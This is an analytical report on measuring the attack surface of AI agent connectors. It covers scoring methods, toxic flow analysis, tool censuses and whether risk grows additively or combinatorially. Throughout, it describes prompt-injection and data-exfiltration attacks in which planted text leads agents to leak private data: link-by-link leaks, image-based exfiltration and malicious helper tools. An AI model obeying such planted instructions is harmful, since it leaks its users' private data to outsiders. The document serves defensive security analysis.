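| Documents | 18 → 18 | 0.125 → 0.700 | 15.75 → 5.40 | 8.3% → 25.0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 23 → 28 | 0.145 → 0.690 | 19.67 → 8.68 | 75.0% → 50.0% |

The email server kept all its functions, so its exposure stayed at 14 while its residual risk fell by 60%. With both numbers, a buyer can tell a connector that does little from one that does a lot under tight control.

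The document server shows why the result should be checked with a live test. After hardening, its residual risk fell by two-thirds, but attacks succeeded three times as often. Hao and Tan attribute this to changes in the agent's behaviour that a static description of the server cannot capture. The tests were small, with 36 runs per workflow, so the increase may also be partly due to chance.

The bill of materials was more clearly useful for finding mistakes. Checks based on it caught all 12 instances of four types of mistake, with 9 false alarms, while checks based on a plain list of components or of input formats caught none. Detecting two other types, in which data passes from one tool to another or from an image into a tool call, requires a record of an actual run. In a larger test on four older OpenAI models, 31.9% of 2,579 attack runs succeeded. Hao and Tan set the weights for exposure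 and control coverage by hand and suggest calibrating them against test results like these in future work.

### A mail connector with and without sending

A small example shows how such scores behave. Suppose a mail connector has three tools, for searching, reading and sending, and the attacker is an outsider who can email the user. The weights here are purely illustrative:

- **Tools:** searching counts 1, reading 2 and sending 4. Effort is 1 for every tool, because the agent already has the user's access and the host does not ask for confirmation.
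- **Channels:** the credential counts 1 if it permits reading mail, plus 1 if it permits sending.
- **Data items:** an inbox that anyone can write to counts 1.

The read-only version lacks the sending tool and the permission to send. The table also includes a notifier, a separate connector that can only send email.

| Connector | Tools | Tools, if reading counts 4 | Channels | Data items | WAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
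| Full mail connector | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Read-only mail connector | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Notifier | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Removing the sending tool cuts the tool score from 7 to 3 and the channel score from 2 to 1. The data score does not change, because outsiders can still supply text that the model reads.

The full connector ranks above the read-only version under any non-negative weights because it has all the same tools and one more. Whether the read-only connector ranks above the notifier depends on the weight given to reading. The notifier has the higher tool score when reading counts 2, and the read-only connector does when reading counts 4. A lawyer with confidential correspondence could reasonably choose 4, and someone who uses the account for newsletters could choose 2.

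Iyer and Suresh Babu's weights give the read-only connector a score of 0, the same as having no connector. That makes sense for their goal of stopping unauthorized actions, but it leaves out the private mail the connector exposes and the planted text it lets in. Their measure also gives the full connector and the notifier the same score of 4, although only the full connector can read the user's mail and send it to a stranger without help from another tool. My illustrative sum also adds nothing for this combination of abilities, since the full connector's 7 is just the read-only version's 3 plus the notifier's 4.

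Google lists nine tools for the real Gmail connector, and none of them sends email. Four are read-only. The other five create drafts or add and remove labels, which are medium-risk actions under Iyer and Suresh Babu's definitions. The connector's WAS is therefore 5, higher than the imaginary connector's 4, even though the imaginary one can send email.

### Bundled tools, disputed weights and broad credentials

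Four of those five medium-risk tools add or remove labels on single messages or whole threads. If Google merged the four into one tool with a field for the action, the WAS would fall from 5 to 2, but the connector's capabilities would not change. Any score based on the number of tools can be lowered this way, the same loophole that Howard saw in his Windows score.

The obvious fix is to count the distinct actions a tool allows and examine its input fields. A researcher at the security company Rapid7, who examined the tools of working MCP servers, considered loosely restricted inputs, such as fields that accept any web address or file path, far more dangerous than clever prompts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that limits on an agent's authority have to cover each call's inputs and returned data, as well as the list of visible tools.

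Counting actions does not work for very general tools, because nobody can list every action they allow. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, gives the example of a mouse-clicking tool, which lets an agent carry out a wide range of tasks on a computer. For such tools, the classic measure can fall back on scoring the privilege the tool runs with, assuming that an attacker could use all of it.

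The weights are harder to fix, because researchers disagree about how much worse a severe item is than a moderate one. Iyer and Suresh Babu use a ratio of 4 to 1. Kraishan gives high-severity weaknesses 5 points and medium ones 3. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) assigns a weight of 3 or 4 to tools that write data and 8 or 9 to tools with administrator powers. These scales serve different purposes, but the choice between them can change the result of a comparison. Three medium items outweigh one high item under Kraishan's weights (9 to 5) but not under Iyer and Suresh Babu's (3 to 4).

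An analyst can vary the weights over a reasonable range and report only the rankings that hold throughout. The ranking of a connector against a cut-down version of itself will always hold, and users often need that comparison when deciding which tools to switch on.

Publishers' labels could make the scoring more consistent. The Model Context Protocol lets a publisher mark a tool as read-only, destructive or in contact with the outside world, and an unlabeled tool counts as destructive and in contact with the outside world. However, under the specification, hosts should not trust these labels unless they trust the server, because a malicious publisher can mark a tool that sends data as read-only.

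Automatic scoring can also mislead, because a scanner may give a 0 to code it can't analyze and the same score to servers with quite different flaws. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a scanner that adds up weighted capabilities, such as writing files or running commands. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, its code analysis gave all seven JavaScript servers a 0 because it handled only Python. When the scanner ran the same seven servers in a sandbox, they scored between 60.7 and 65.3 out of 100. Five of them scored exactly 60.7, although their flaws ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages and a deceptive name.

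A connector may have permissions that its tools don't use. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of tools that summarize email but have permission to send or delete it. A connector's code can also do more than its tool list suggests. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analysed 2,562 MCP applications and found network functions in 1,438 of them and functions that use system resources in 1,237.

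This gap matters most when an attacker takes over the connector or steals its credential, as in the Mittwald breach, because the attacker is no longer limited to the listed tools. A cautious analyst would score the tools and the credential separately, as the mail example does, and use the credential's score for such attackers. Developers can narrow the gap by requesting the narrowest permission their application needs, as Google tells them to.

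Sometimes even the narrowest permission available allows more than a connector's tools do. The Gmail connector asks for one permission to read mail and another, gmail.compose, for drafts. According to documentation from the email software company Nylas, gmail.compose is the narrowest permission that covers drafts, and it also allows sending. A connector that can only write drafts therefore has to hold a credential that can send them. That credential puts it level with the full connector in the example, even though its tool list is close to the read-only one's.

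## Finding the dangerous flows between connectors

Scoring each connector separately misses the harm that several allow together. In the earlier example of the planted conference post, three connectors each worked as intended, but together they leaked the user's access keys because the model's context linked them. An analyst can find such routes only by looking at tools in sequence.

### Three abilities and one context

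Simon Willison gave this pattern its usual name, the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users against combining three kinds of tool:

- An untrusted-input tool brings in text that an outsider could have written.
- A private-data tool reads information the user would not want disclosed.
- An outbound tool can send text to a place an outsider can read.

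A tool or connector can belong to more than one kind. A tool that reads email brings in strangers' text and exposes private messages. GitHub's official connector belonged to all three kinds because it could read issues (bug reports and requests) that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

Tools that can send data out are easy to overlook. Willison pointed out that any tool that can make a web request can do this, even if it only loads an image. A link that the user clicks can also send data out. When researchers found such leaks in AI products, the makers usually fixed them by blocking the outgoing route. A user who combines connectors from several publishers can't rely on such a fix, because no single company is responsible for the combination.

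The underlying problem is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler permission to write to the directory where the compiler was stored, so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from both the user and Tymshare, and could not separate the two when it wrote the debugging output.

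Hardy noted that the compiler's code was correct when written but became wrong when the company added the permission. Nobody could have foreseen this without examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A new connector can likewise make an agent's existing tool dangerous without changing it.

Hardy's remedy was a "capability", a single object that identifies a file and authorizes its use, so the compiler has to specify whose authority it is using. This is harder to apply to a language model, which can't reliably keep instructions from different sources apart.

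### Toxic flow analysis

In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025) turned the pattern into a method called toxic flow analysis and added a preview of it to its scanner, MCP-scan. "Toxic flow" is the company's term for a dangerous flow. According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the method builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, then identifies and scores those that would violate security. In practice, an analyst has to label the tools, draw the flows, remove the implausible ones and test the rest.

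In an example loosely based on one from the security company Snyk, a coding assistant has three tools. One reads public issues, one reads private code, and one deletes branches, which are separate lines of work on the code. The user is considering adding a connector that can send a web request to any address and read the reply.

The analyst first labels each tool. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* uses the three labels above, under slightly different names, and adds a fourth for destructive tools, whose actions cannot be undone.

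| Tool | Untrusted input | Private data | Outbound | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read public issues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read private code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Delete a branch | No | No | No | Yes |
| Send a web request (new) | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The labels that publishers can set under the Model Context Protocol are not enough for this step, even when they are accurate. No label identifies private data, and the label for contact with the outside world does not distinguish tools that bring text in from tools that send it out.

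The next step is to draw every sequence that matches one of two patterns. A data leak needs an untrusted-input tool, a private-data tool and an outbound tool. A destructive flow needs only an untrusted-input tool and a destructive one. The assistant already has one destructive flow, from public issues to deleting a branch. The new connector adds three flows:

1. Public issues → private code → web request.
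2. Web reply → private code → web request.
3. Web reply → delete a branch.

The connector adds only one tool, but its marginal attack surface is three flows. The result would differ for an agent with other tools, so the analyst has to repeat the analysis whenever the agent's tools change, as Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* also recommends.

Many of the flows on such a list will matter little. Snyk suggests ranking them by the sensitivity of the data, the ease of exploitation, the breadth of access and the type of destination. An analyst can remove a flow from the list if the host enforces a rule that blocks it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for example, limits outgoing requests from ChatGPT. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed it because the limits do not depend on an AI model that an attacker could also deceive.

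Claude's web-fetching tool could send data out even though a strict rule seemed to prevent this. Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Paul's site offered a link for each letter, so the sequence of pages Claude opened spelled out these details. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

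Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similar problem. It could email the user without approval, and the email could contain externally hosted images that sent data to an outsider when displayed. This flow looks harmless because the message goes to the user's own inbox. An analyst who removes a flow should therefore record the rule that blocks it and check the flow again if the rule changes.

The last step is to try the remaining flows in a running agent, using a test account and harmless marker data in place of real secrets. Testers should repeat each test because a model may follow planted instructions in one run and ignore them in the next. Invariant Labs' method can also use records from agents already in use.

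Snyk now maintains the scanner as Agent Scan. To read a local connector's tool descriptions, the scanner has to run the connector's launch command, which could run malicious code, so Snyk advises scanning untrusted connectors in a sandbox. The scanner also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis.

In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), the technology consultancy Thoughtworks considered the technique promising but still in its early stages. Invariant Labs and Snyk gave no error rates in their announcements, so the best evidence on accuracy comes from academic studies of similar methods.

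### A census of 12,230 tools

Zhao and colleagues used a system called MCP-SEC to do the labelling on a large scale. They gathered 1,360 servers from three public directories, only including those that a single command could install and start. MCP-SEC connected to each server, requested its list of tools and gave the whole list to a language model, which assigned the three labels and explained its reasoning. Three people then checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote.

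This stage flagged 5,666 of the 12,230 tools, or 46%. The team then had Cursor call the flagged tools, using planted marker data where possible, and checked in the logs whether each tool did what its label implied. They confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers.

| Confirmed abilities | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input only | 472 | 121 |
| Private data only | 391 | 149 |
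| Outbound only | 180 | 89 |
| Untrusted input and private data | 9 | 2 |
| Private data and outbound | 4 | 3 |
| Untrusted input and outbound | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| Published total | 1,062 | 370 |

The server rows add up to 368, two fewer than the published total, but nearly all the servers with a confirmed tool had only one of the three abilities. Although each ability was common on its own, a reviewer who examined the servers one at a time would have found a complete data leak in just two of them. One of the two tools with all three abilities runs any command on the user's computer, so it can fetch a page, read a file and upload that file.

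The language model's labels were fairly accurate. From descriptions alone, it had a precision (the share of its labels that were correct) of 85.5% and a recall (the share of correct labels it found) of 98.0%. Precision was lowest for outbound tools, at 81.1%. When the model judged logs of live calls, its precision was 95.1% and its recall 98.8%. These figures may be too high, because the human reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning before giving their own.

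The 8.7% is best read as a minimum. About 30% of the servers needed outside services that the team could not easily access, for instance because signup required a credit card. Others needed a database or other complex setup, or did not run reliably. The team could not confirm dangerous tools on any of these servers. Connectors that need an account are also the most likely to hold private data.

The results for individual categories suggest a further undercount. Only 3 of the 54 communication and email servers had a confirmed untrusted-input tool, although reading messages usually means reading other people's text. In the list of servers with the most risky tools, a connector for the news forum Hacker News has nine outbound tools and no untrusted-input tool. That looks like a mistake, since anyone can post on the forum. Such an error can hide a whole group of flows, because the search never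 starts from a tool without the untrusted-input label.

### Testing ten chains

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether an agent would follow such flows. They built ten chains from popular tools of each kind, nine of them by random pairing across servers. For each chain, they planted instructions in content that the first tool would fetch and gave Cursor an ordinary request that led it to that content. They repeated each test ten times and counted a run as successful if the private data reached the intended receiver.

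| Untrusted input | Private data | Outbound | Successes in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch: web page | Filesystem: file | Gmail: email | 8 |
| Playwright: web page | Desktop Commander: settings | Notion: page content | 7 |
| HAL: web page | Excel: spreadsheet | Feishu: new document | 6 |
| Web Fetcher: web page | Slack: channel history | Instantly: new campaign | 4 |
| Gmail: email | Desktop Commander: recent tool calls | Mcp-Proxy: new issue | 3 |
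| Microsoft 365: email | Microsoft 365: email | Microsoft 365: email | 3 |
| GitMCP: web page | Everything: system variables | Slack: message | 2 |
| FireCrawl: web page | Linear: projects | Monday.com: new item | 2 |
| Web Research: web page | SQL Alchemy: database | Linear: new issue | 1 |
| Bright Data: web page | Monday.com: board items | Discogs: new folder | 0 |

Nine of the ten chains worked at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The planted text reached the model every time, so whether a run succeeded depended on what the model did next. The count of working chains is more useful for listing the flows an attacker could use, and the success rate across runs is more useful for estimating how often an attack would work.

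Zhao and colleagues concluded that a chain is more likely to succeed when its tools have related functions. They pointed to a chain that failed in all ten runs, which combined a web scraper, a work planner and a music catalogue. If they are right, an analyst could remove flows between unrelated tools. The other results only weakly support their conclusion. The Microsoft 365 chain, whose tools all handle email, succeeded three times, while a chain that went from a web page through a program's settings to Notion succeeded seven times. The chain that always failed could also have a true success rate of up to about 26%, so its failures aren't a safe reason to remove a flow.

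The ten-chain test used Cursor's default Auto setting. In a second test, the team tried the chain from Fetch through Filesystem to Gmail on six named models from 2025 or earlier, in up to five hosts and with three styles of planted text.

| Model | Successful runs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
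| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 | 75 |

Every attempt against GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed, though this result covers only this one chain. According to Willison, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in a later test commissioned by Anthropic. The host can also matter, since nine of the twelve successes against GPT-4.1 came in one host, Codex.

In both tests, the hosts ran tool calls without asking the user. A careful user might have stopped some of the attacks, but Zhao and colleagues cite usage statistics from Anthropic in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones let the agent run without approving each action.

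### When a tool's publisher is the attacker

The three labels assume that the attack starts in content from outside, but a malicious publisher can instead start it in a tool's description. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied tools that pose as helpers for honest tools. One might offer to prepare an honest tool's input, and another to check its output. If the agent accepts the offer, the malicious tool can collect data from the task, which the researchers call cross-tool harvesting, or change the data, which they call polluting.

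In one demonstration, a tool described as validating financial data raised share prices by 10% before the agent reported them. Another, described as checking an address the user had entered, also collected the user's current location. Both tools roughly matched their descriptions, so their calls would have looked normal in a log.

Li and colleagues automated the attack in a scanner called Chord. For each real tool, Chord wrote a malicious companion and ran five tests with the companion before the real tool and five with it after. They applied Chord to 66 tools from the libraries of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The companion inserted itself into the task for 50 of the 66 tools (75%), harvested data from 48 (72%) and polluted the results of 45 (68%).

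A tool counted as vulnerable if one test in a set of five succeeded, so the totals look worse than the typical result. Among the LangChain tools open to harvesting, the median success rate was 100% when the companion ran first and 30% when it ran second. The 75% measures how readily the agent accepted an unnecessary helper, not whether the honest tools had flaws in their code. The sample left out tools that required payment or a complicated setup, and newer models may behave differently.

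Four existing defences had little effect when the team tried them on ten of the tools. One of them, a detector that looks for instructions in tool results, rarely flagged anything because the malicious tools returned only plausible data.

To cover this attacker, an analyst has to treat every tool description from an untrusted publisher as untrusted input, even if the tool fetches nothing. Toxic flow analysis also needs a third pattern for polluting, which can harm the user without leaking or deleting anything. Invariant Labs' scanner provides a partial safeguard by raising an alarm when a description mentions a tool from another server, but a companion can avoid the alarm by loading its real description later from the attacker's server.

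### Finding flows in source code

Developers who write their own agents can look for flows before running them. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that builds a dependency graph from an agent's source code. The nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, stored memory and controls such as approval steps. The edges show how these parts connect, which parts can pass control to others and where data can travel.

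The graph can show links that a list of tools would not. In the researchers' example, one agent can search the web and another can send email. The first can hand its task to the second, and the two share a memory, so text from the web could influence an email. The graph also includes the approval step for the email tool, which helps an analyst decide whether the flow is plausible.

AgentFlow reports a risk when information from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can reach a sensitive tool, and that information can enter the tool's inputs. This test is broader than the test for the three-part data leak because it does not require a private-data tool. AgentFlow reported risks in 238 of 5,399 public agent programs (4.4%), most often involving tools that send data out.

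Wang and colleagues checked 100 of the reports by hand and judged 73 to be real. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 occurred because AgentFlow labelled the tool at the end of a valid path as more dangerous than it was. For example, the tool might only read a database or work as a restricted calculator.

The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no AgentFlow report, and found nine missed risks. Some of these agents chose their tools while running or used custom code that AgentFlow did not recognize. If such agents are common among the 5,161 programs without a report, AgentFlow could have missed more risks than it found.

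AgentFlow works on Python programs built with five common frameworks. It does not cover finished products such as Claude Code, so their users can't use it to find out what another connector would add. It also treats each tool as a single step and does not follow data through the tool's own code. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) traces data through the code of MCP servers and confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 of them. In some paths, text from the model's request reached a command that runs on the user's machine. In others, content fetched from outside reached a dangerous operation several steps later.

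Wang and colleagues suggest using their graph to choose which paths to test in a running agent. Programs such as ChainFuzzer, which looks for flaws in multi-tool workflows, could then show which of those paths an attacker can exploit.

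## Does attack surface grow additively or combinatorially?

Let *S* be the connectors a user already has, *c* a new one, and *F* the measure of attack surface that the analyst has chosen. Then:

**marginal attack surface of *c* = *F*(*S* with *c*) − *F*(*S*)**

If *F* is a sum of weights, like the classic measure for servers, *c* adds the same amount to every *S*. Under most other measures, the amount depends on what *S* already contains. Whether attack surface grows additively or combinatorially therefore depends on *F*, and the right *F* depends on which attacks worry the user.

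### Growth under different measures

A count of tools grows additively. A connector with four tools adds four to the count, whether the user has two other connectors or twenty.

Dangerous flows, such as data leaks, can grow much faster. If the agent has *u* untrusted-input tools, *p* private-data tools and *x* outbound tools, then:

**number of three-step flows = *u* × *p* × *x***

A new outbound tool adds *u* × *p* flows, one for each pair of an untrusted-input tool and a private-data tool. If the agent has no private-data tool, the new tool adds no flows. For example, an agent with twenty tools for reading the web, one for sending messages and none for private data has no flows. Adding a file-reading tool, its first private-data tool, creates twenty.

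If the three kinds of tool grow in proportion, doubling the number of tools multiplies the flows by eight. This cubic growth is steep but far slower than exponential growth, which appears when the analyst puts no limit on the length or content of a chain. With *n* tools there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets of one or more tools, so each new tool roughly doubles the number of sets. The table assumes each tool has one label and the three kinds are equally common.

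| Measure | 3 tools | 6 tools | 12 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Pairs of tools | 3 | 15 | 66 |
| Three-step flows | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Possible sets of tools | 7 | 63 | 4,095 |

An analyst can list only the minimal dangerous sets instead of examining all 4,095, because a dangerous set stays dangerous when the user adds more tools. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that these minimal sets mark the whole boundary between safe and unsafe combinations. In the table's example, they are the 64 flows.

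Spera's main theorem is that two agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden capability and still reach it together. In the smallest example, the forbidden capability requires two others that are harmless separately. A diagram whose arrows mean "having this capability is enough to get that one" can't represent this case. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and concludes from it that checking each component separately can never guarantee that the combination is safe.

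The theorem does not show how often such cases occur. Spera also examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% had a step that needed several earlier results at once. Joint requirements are therefore common in ordinary tasks, but the figure does not measure how many are dangerous.

Checking connectors in pairs can also miss a danger. An issue reader, a file store and a message sender together make a complete data leak possible, even though no two of them do.

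Another possible measure is the probability that a setup contains at least one dangerous flow. It treats a setup with eighteen dangerous flows the same as a setup with one. Because a probability can't exceed 1, each new connector must eventually raise it by less, even while the number of flows keeps rising.

### Five connectors and eighteen flows

Suppose a user installs five connectors in the order below. Each connector counts once, even if it has more than one label. The mail connector, which can both read and send, has all three labels.

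| Connector added | *u* | *p* | *x* | Flows so far | Increase | Average increase over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue reader | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.17 |
| File store | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Message sender | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.17 |
| Web tool that reads and sends | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |
| Mail | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 14 | 6.33 |

The mail connector adds fourteen flows here, but it would have added only one if the user had installed it first. The file store seems to add nothing, although all four flows that existed before the mail connector was installed pass through it. A reviewer who attributed each increase to the connector just installed would mostly blame the last one.

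The Shapley value, from game theory, is a remedy. It averages a connector's increase over every possible order of installation, which means 120 orders for five connectors. For flow counts, dividing each flow equally among the connectors it needs is a shortcut that gives the same result. A flow from the issue reader through the file store to the message sender adds a third of a point to each, and the flow that runs entirely through mail adds a whole point to mail. The last column shows the results, which also add up to eighteen.

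The average is useful for deciding which installed connector to restrict first. The plain increase is more useful for deciding whether to add a connector, because the user's other connectors are already in place. The average also changes whenever the set of connectors does, so a store could not list it as a permanent property of a connector.

These counts assume an outside attacker. Adding a unit converter to the five connectors would create no new flows for an outsider. If the converter's publisher were malicious, it would create six, because the publisher could start from the converter's description and combine either of two private-data connectors with any of three outbound ones.

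Every leak needs all three abilities, so the user can stop all the leaks by removing the ability that the fewest connectors provide. Before the mail connector is added, removing the file store is enough. Afterwards, the user would have to remove both the file store and mail's access to private messages. Adding mail therefore raises the number of flows from four to eighteen, but raises the number of connectors the user must restrict only from one to two.

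### Testing a widely repeated estimate

In July 2025, the API security company Pynt (2025) published figures suggesting that risk rises steeply with the number of connectors. Its chief security scientist, Golan Yosef, examined 281 popular MCP setups and found that 13% accepted input from untrusted sources, such as web pages or emails, and 72% exposed a sensitive capability, from basic file operations to calls to cloud services. The 9% that did both counted as high-risk.

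Pynt also estimated the risk of combining connectors. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the estimates as 9% for one connector, 36% for two, 52% for three, 71% for five and 92% for ten. It adds that Yosef did not disclose the formula or method behind them.

The published shares allow a check. Suppose each connector is an independent random draw from a population with Pynt's shares. A set of *n* connectors is high-risk if at least one accepts untrusted input and at least one has a sensitive capability, and these can be the same connector. The chance that none accepts untrusted input is 0.87ⁿ, and the chance that none has a sensitive capability is 0.28ⁿ. Subtracting both from 1 subtracts twice the cases in which no connector has either trait. The share of connectors with neither trait is 1 − 0.13 − 0.72 + 0.09 = 0.24, so the formula adds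 those cases back once:

**P(*n*) = 1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ**

This is the inclusion-exclusion rule. For two connectors, it gives 1 − 0.7569 − 0.0784 + 0.0576 = 0.2223, or 22%. The table compares the results with Pynt's estimates. It also shows the chance that a set includes at least one connector with both traits, and a stricter calculation explained below.

| Connectors | Pynt's estimate | Calculated from Pynt's shares | At least one connector with both traits | Calculated from MCP-SEC counts |
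|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% | 38% | 4% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 61% | 21% |

If connectors are selected independently, a set of ten has at most a 75% chance of including both a sensitive capability and a connector that accepts untrusted input. This limit holds even if every connector has a sensitive capability, because only 13% of connectors accept untrusted input, and the chance that none of the ten does is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%. To reach 92%, at least 22% of connectors would have to accept untrusted input.

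Pynt's last three figures are close to what you would get if each connector had an independent 22% chance of making the whole setup high-risk, but its figures for one and two connectors fit less well. That rule gives 53%, 71% and 92% for the last three, but 22% for one connector and 39% for two, where Pynt has 9% and 36%. Pynt also published no share of 22%. Yosef may have weighted the combinations differently, for example towards connectors that people use together. Without the formula, nobody else can tell whether the higher figures reflect real setups or a mistake.

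The table also shows two reasons for the rise. With more connectors, the user is more likely to pick one that is dangerous by itself, which alone raises the risk from 9% to 61% at ten connectors. The other 14 percentage points come from connectors that are safe individually but dangerous in combination. Under Pynt's definition, checking connectors individually would therefore deal with most of the calculated risk.

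Others made the estimate sound stronger when they repeated it. The technology news site VentureBeat wrote that ten connectors create a "92% probability of exploitation" and that the threat "compounds exponentially". The 92% describes what a setup contains, not how often anyone attacks it successfully. Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* labels the figure "high-risk", although Pynt's press release also uses the phrase "exploitation risk". The growth is not exponential either. In Pynt's own series, the second connector adds 27 percentage points, the third adds 16, and the last five add about 4 each.

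Yosef did attack some real setups. In one of them, a web scraper fetched a page he had prepared, a second component treated part of the page as an instruction, and a third ran it as a command. Pynt also describes an email that led an agent to run code through a separate code interpreter. These attacks confirm that an attack can spread from one connector to another, but they don't support the percentages.

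### A stricter count gives much lower figures

The census by Zhao and colleagues allows the same calculation for complete data leaks. Their system, MCP-SEC, confirmed an untrusted-input tool on 128 of 1,360 servers, a private-data tool on 155 and an outbound tool on 96.

With three conditions, the rule subtracts the chance of missing each ability, adds back the chance of missing each pair of abilities, and subtracts the chance of missing all three:

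**P(*n*) = 1 − 0.9059ⁿ − 0.8860ⁿ − 0.9294ⁿ + 0.7949ⁿ + 0.8382ⁿ + 0.8191ⁿ − 0.7294ⁿ**

The result is about 1% for three connectors and 21% for ten. Unlike Pynt's curve, this one starts very low, because a leak usually needs three different connectors, and then steepens. Going from five connectors to ten adds 17 percentage points. The curve flattens only after twenty connectors, where it reaches about 60%.

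The number of flows is even more uneven. Random sets of ten connectors have an average of 0.64 flows, but only a fifth of the sets have any, and those have about three on average. A user could therefore add several connectors without creating any flows, then create several with the next one.

Different definitions explain most of the gap between 75% and 21%. The two studies roughly agree on how many connectors bring in untrusted text, 13% for Pynt and 9% for MCP-SEC. But Pynt's other trait is so broad that 72% of connectors have it, while MCP-SEC requires two further abilities, which only 11% and 7% of servers have. Pynt counts a web reader combined with a tool that deletes files as dangerous, but MCP-SEC doesn't, because no private data leaves the system.

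The MCP-SEC counts are also minimums. If the true counts were twice as high for every ability and overlap, the result for ten connectors would rise from 21% to 62%. Three separate conditions magnify any error in the labels, so better labels would improve the estimate more than a better formula would.

People also tend to choose connectors that work together, rather than at random, and a useful combination often has all three abilities. Zhao and colleagues chose Fetch, Filesystem and Gmail for their main test because they considered the three a typical office setup. For a user with that setup, the probability of a complete flow is 100%, not the 1% in the table. For a programmer with ten connectors that only read public documentation, it is zero. Random selection gives a baseline, but estimating the risk to actual users would require lists of the connectors they run together.

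### Counts from real combinations

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined every pair among 1,520 skills downloaded from ClawHub, a public registry. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent much as connectors do. The researchers searched the text and code of each skill for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, then checked the pairs for ten forbidden combinations of those capabilities.

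More than half of the skills matched a forbidden combination alone. The other 651 formed 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of these pairs matched one. The search was deliberately broad, so just mentioning a web address could count as network access. After auditing 200 of the matches, the team estimated that 18.2% of all matches were real risks. That comes to about 4% of the pairs, assuming that when a pair has several matches, they are all real or all false. One person did the audit after seeing the verdicts of two AI models, which may have influenced the result.

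Wang and colleagues' rate of about 4% risky pairs can be used to estimate how many risky pairs a larger set would contain. Five random skills from the 651 form ten pairs, of which 0.4 would be risky on average. Ten skills form 45 pairs, with 1.8 risky on average, and twenty form 190, with 7.7. The number of risky pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of skills because the total number of pairs does, so the study's own contribution is the 4% rate. They left larger sets to future work.

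Their method can rely on pairs because it assumes hostile text is already present. Reading files and sending data are enough for a match, while a complete flow under the three labels also needs a way for hostile text to enter.

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, looked at longer chains. They tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. Their program, ChainFuzzer, worked in four steps:

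1. It searched the code for tools whose inputs could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database, and found 199 of them.
2. It worked backwards to other tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through something they had saved, such as a file. A language model then discarded sequences that no realistic task would need. This left 2,388 candidate chains.
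3. It wrote and revised requests until the agent followed a chain reliably, which it achieved for 2,213 chains.
4. It tried to pass malicious input along each of these chains and checked whether the dangerous operation took place.

ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (83%) needed several tools. With its chain-building step turned off, it found only 63. Testing one tool at a time would therefore have missed most of these flaws.

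Content from outside triggered only 140 of the vulnerabilities, while a malicious user typing instructions into the agent triggered 225. Vulnerabilities that require a malicious user matter to a company that lets strangers use its agent, but much less to someone running an agent on their own computer.

The average application had about 50 tools and 119 candidate chains. That is far fewer chains than the roughly 2,400 ordered pairs that 50 tools can form. The gap is wider if the chains are long. Fifty tools can form more than five million sequences of four, and a sample of 200 chains that the researchers checked by hand averaged 3.7 links between tools. Most possible combinations are useless to an attacker, because one tool's output does not fit the next tool's input or because the chain does not end in a dangerous operation.

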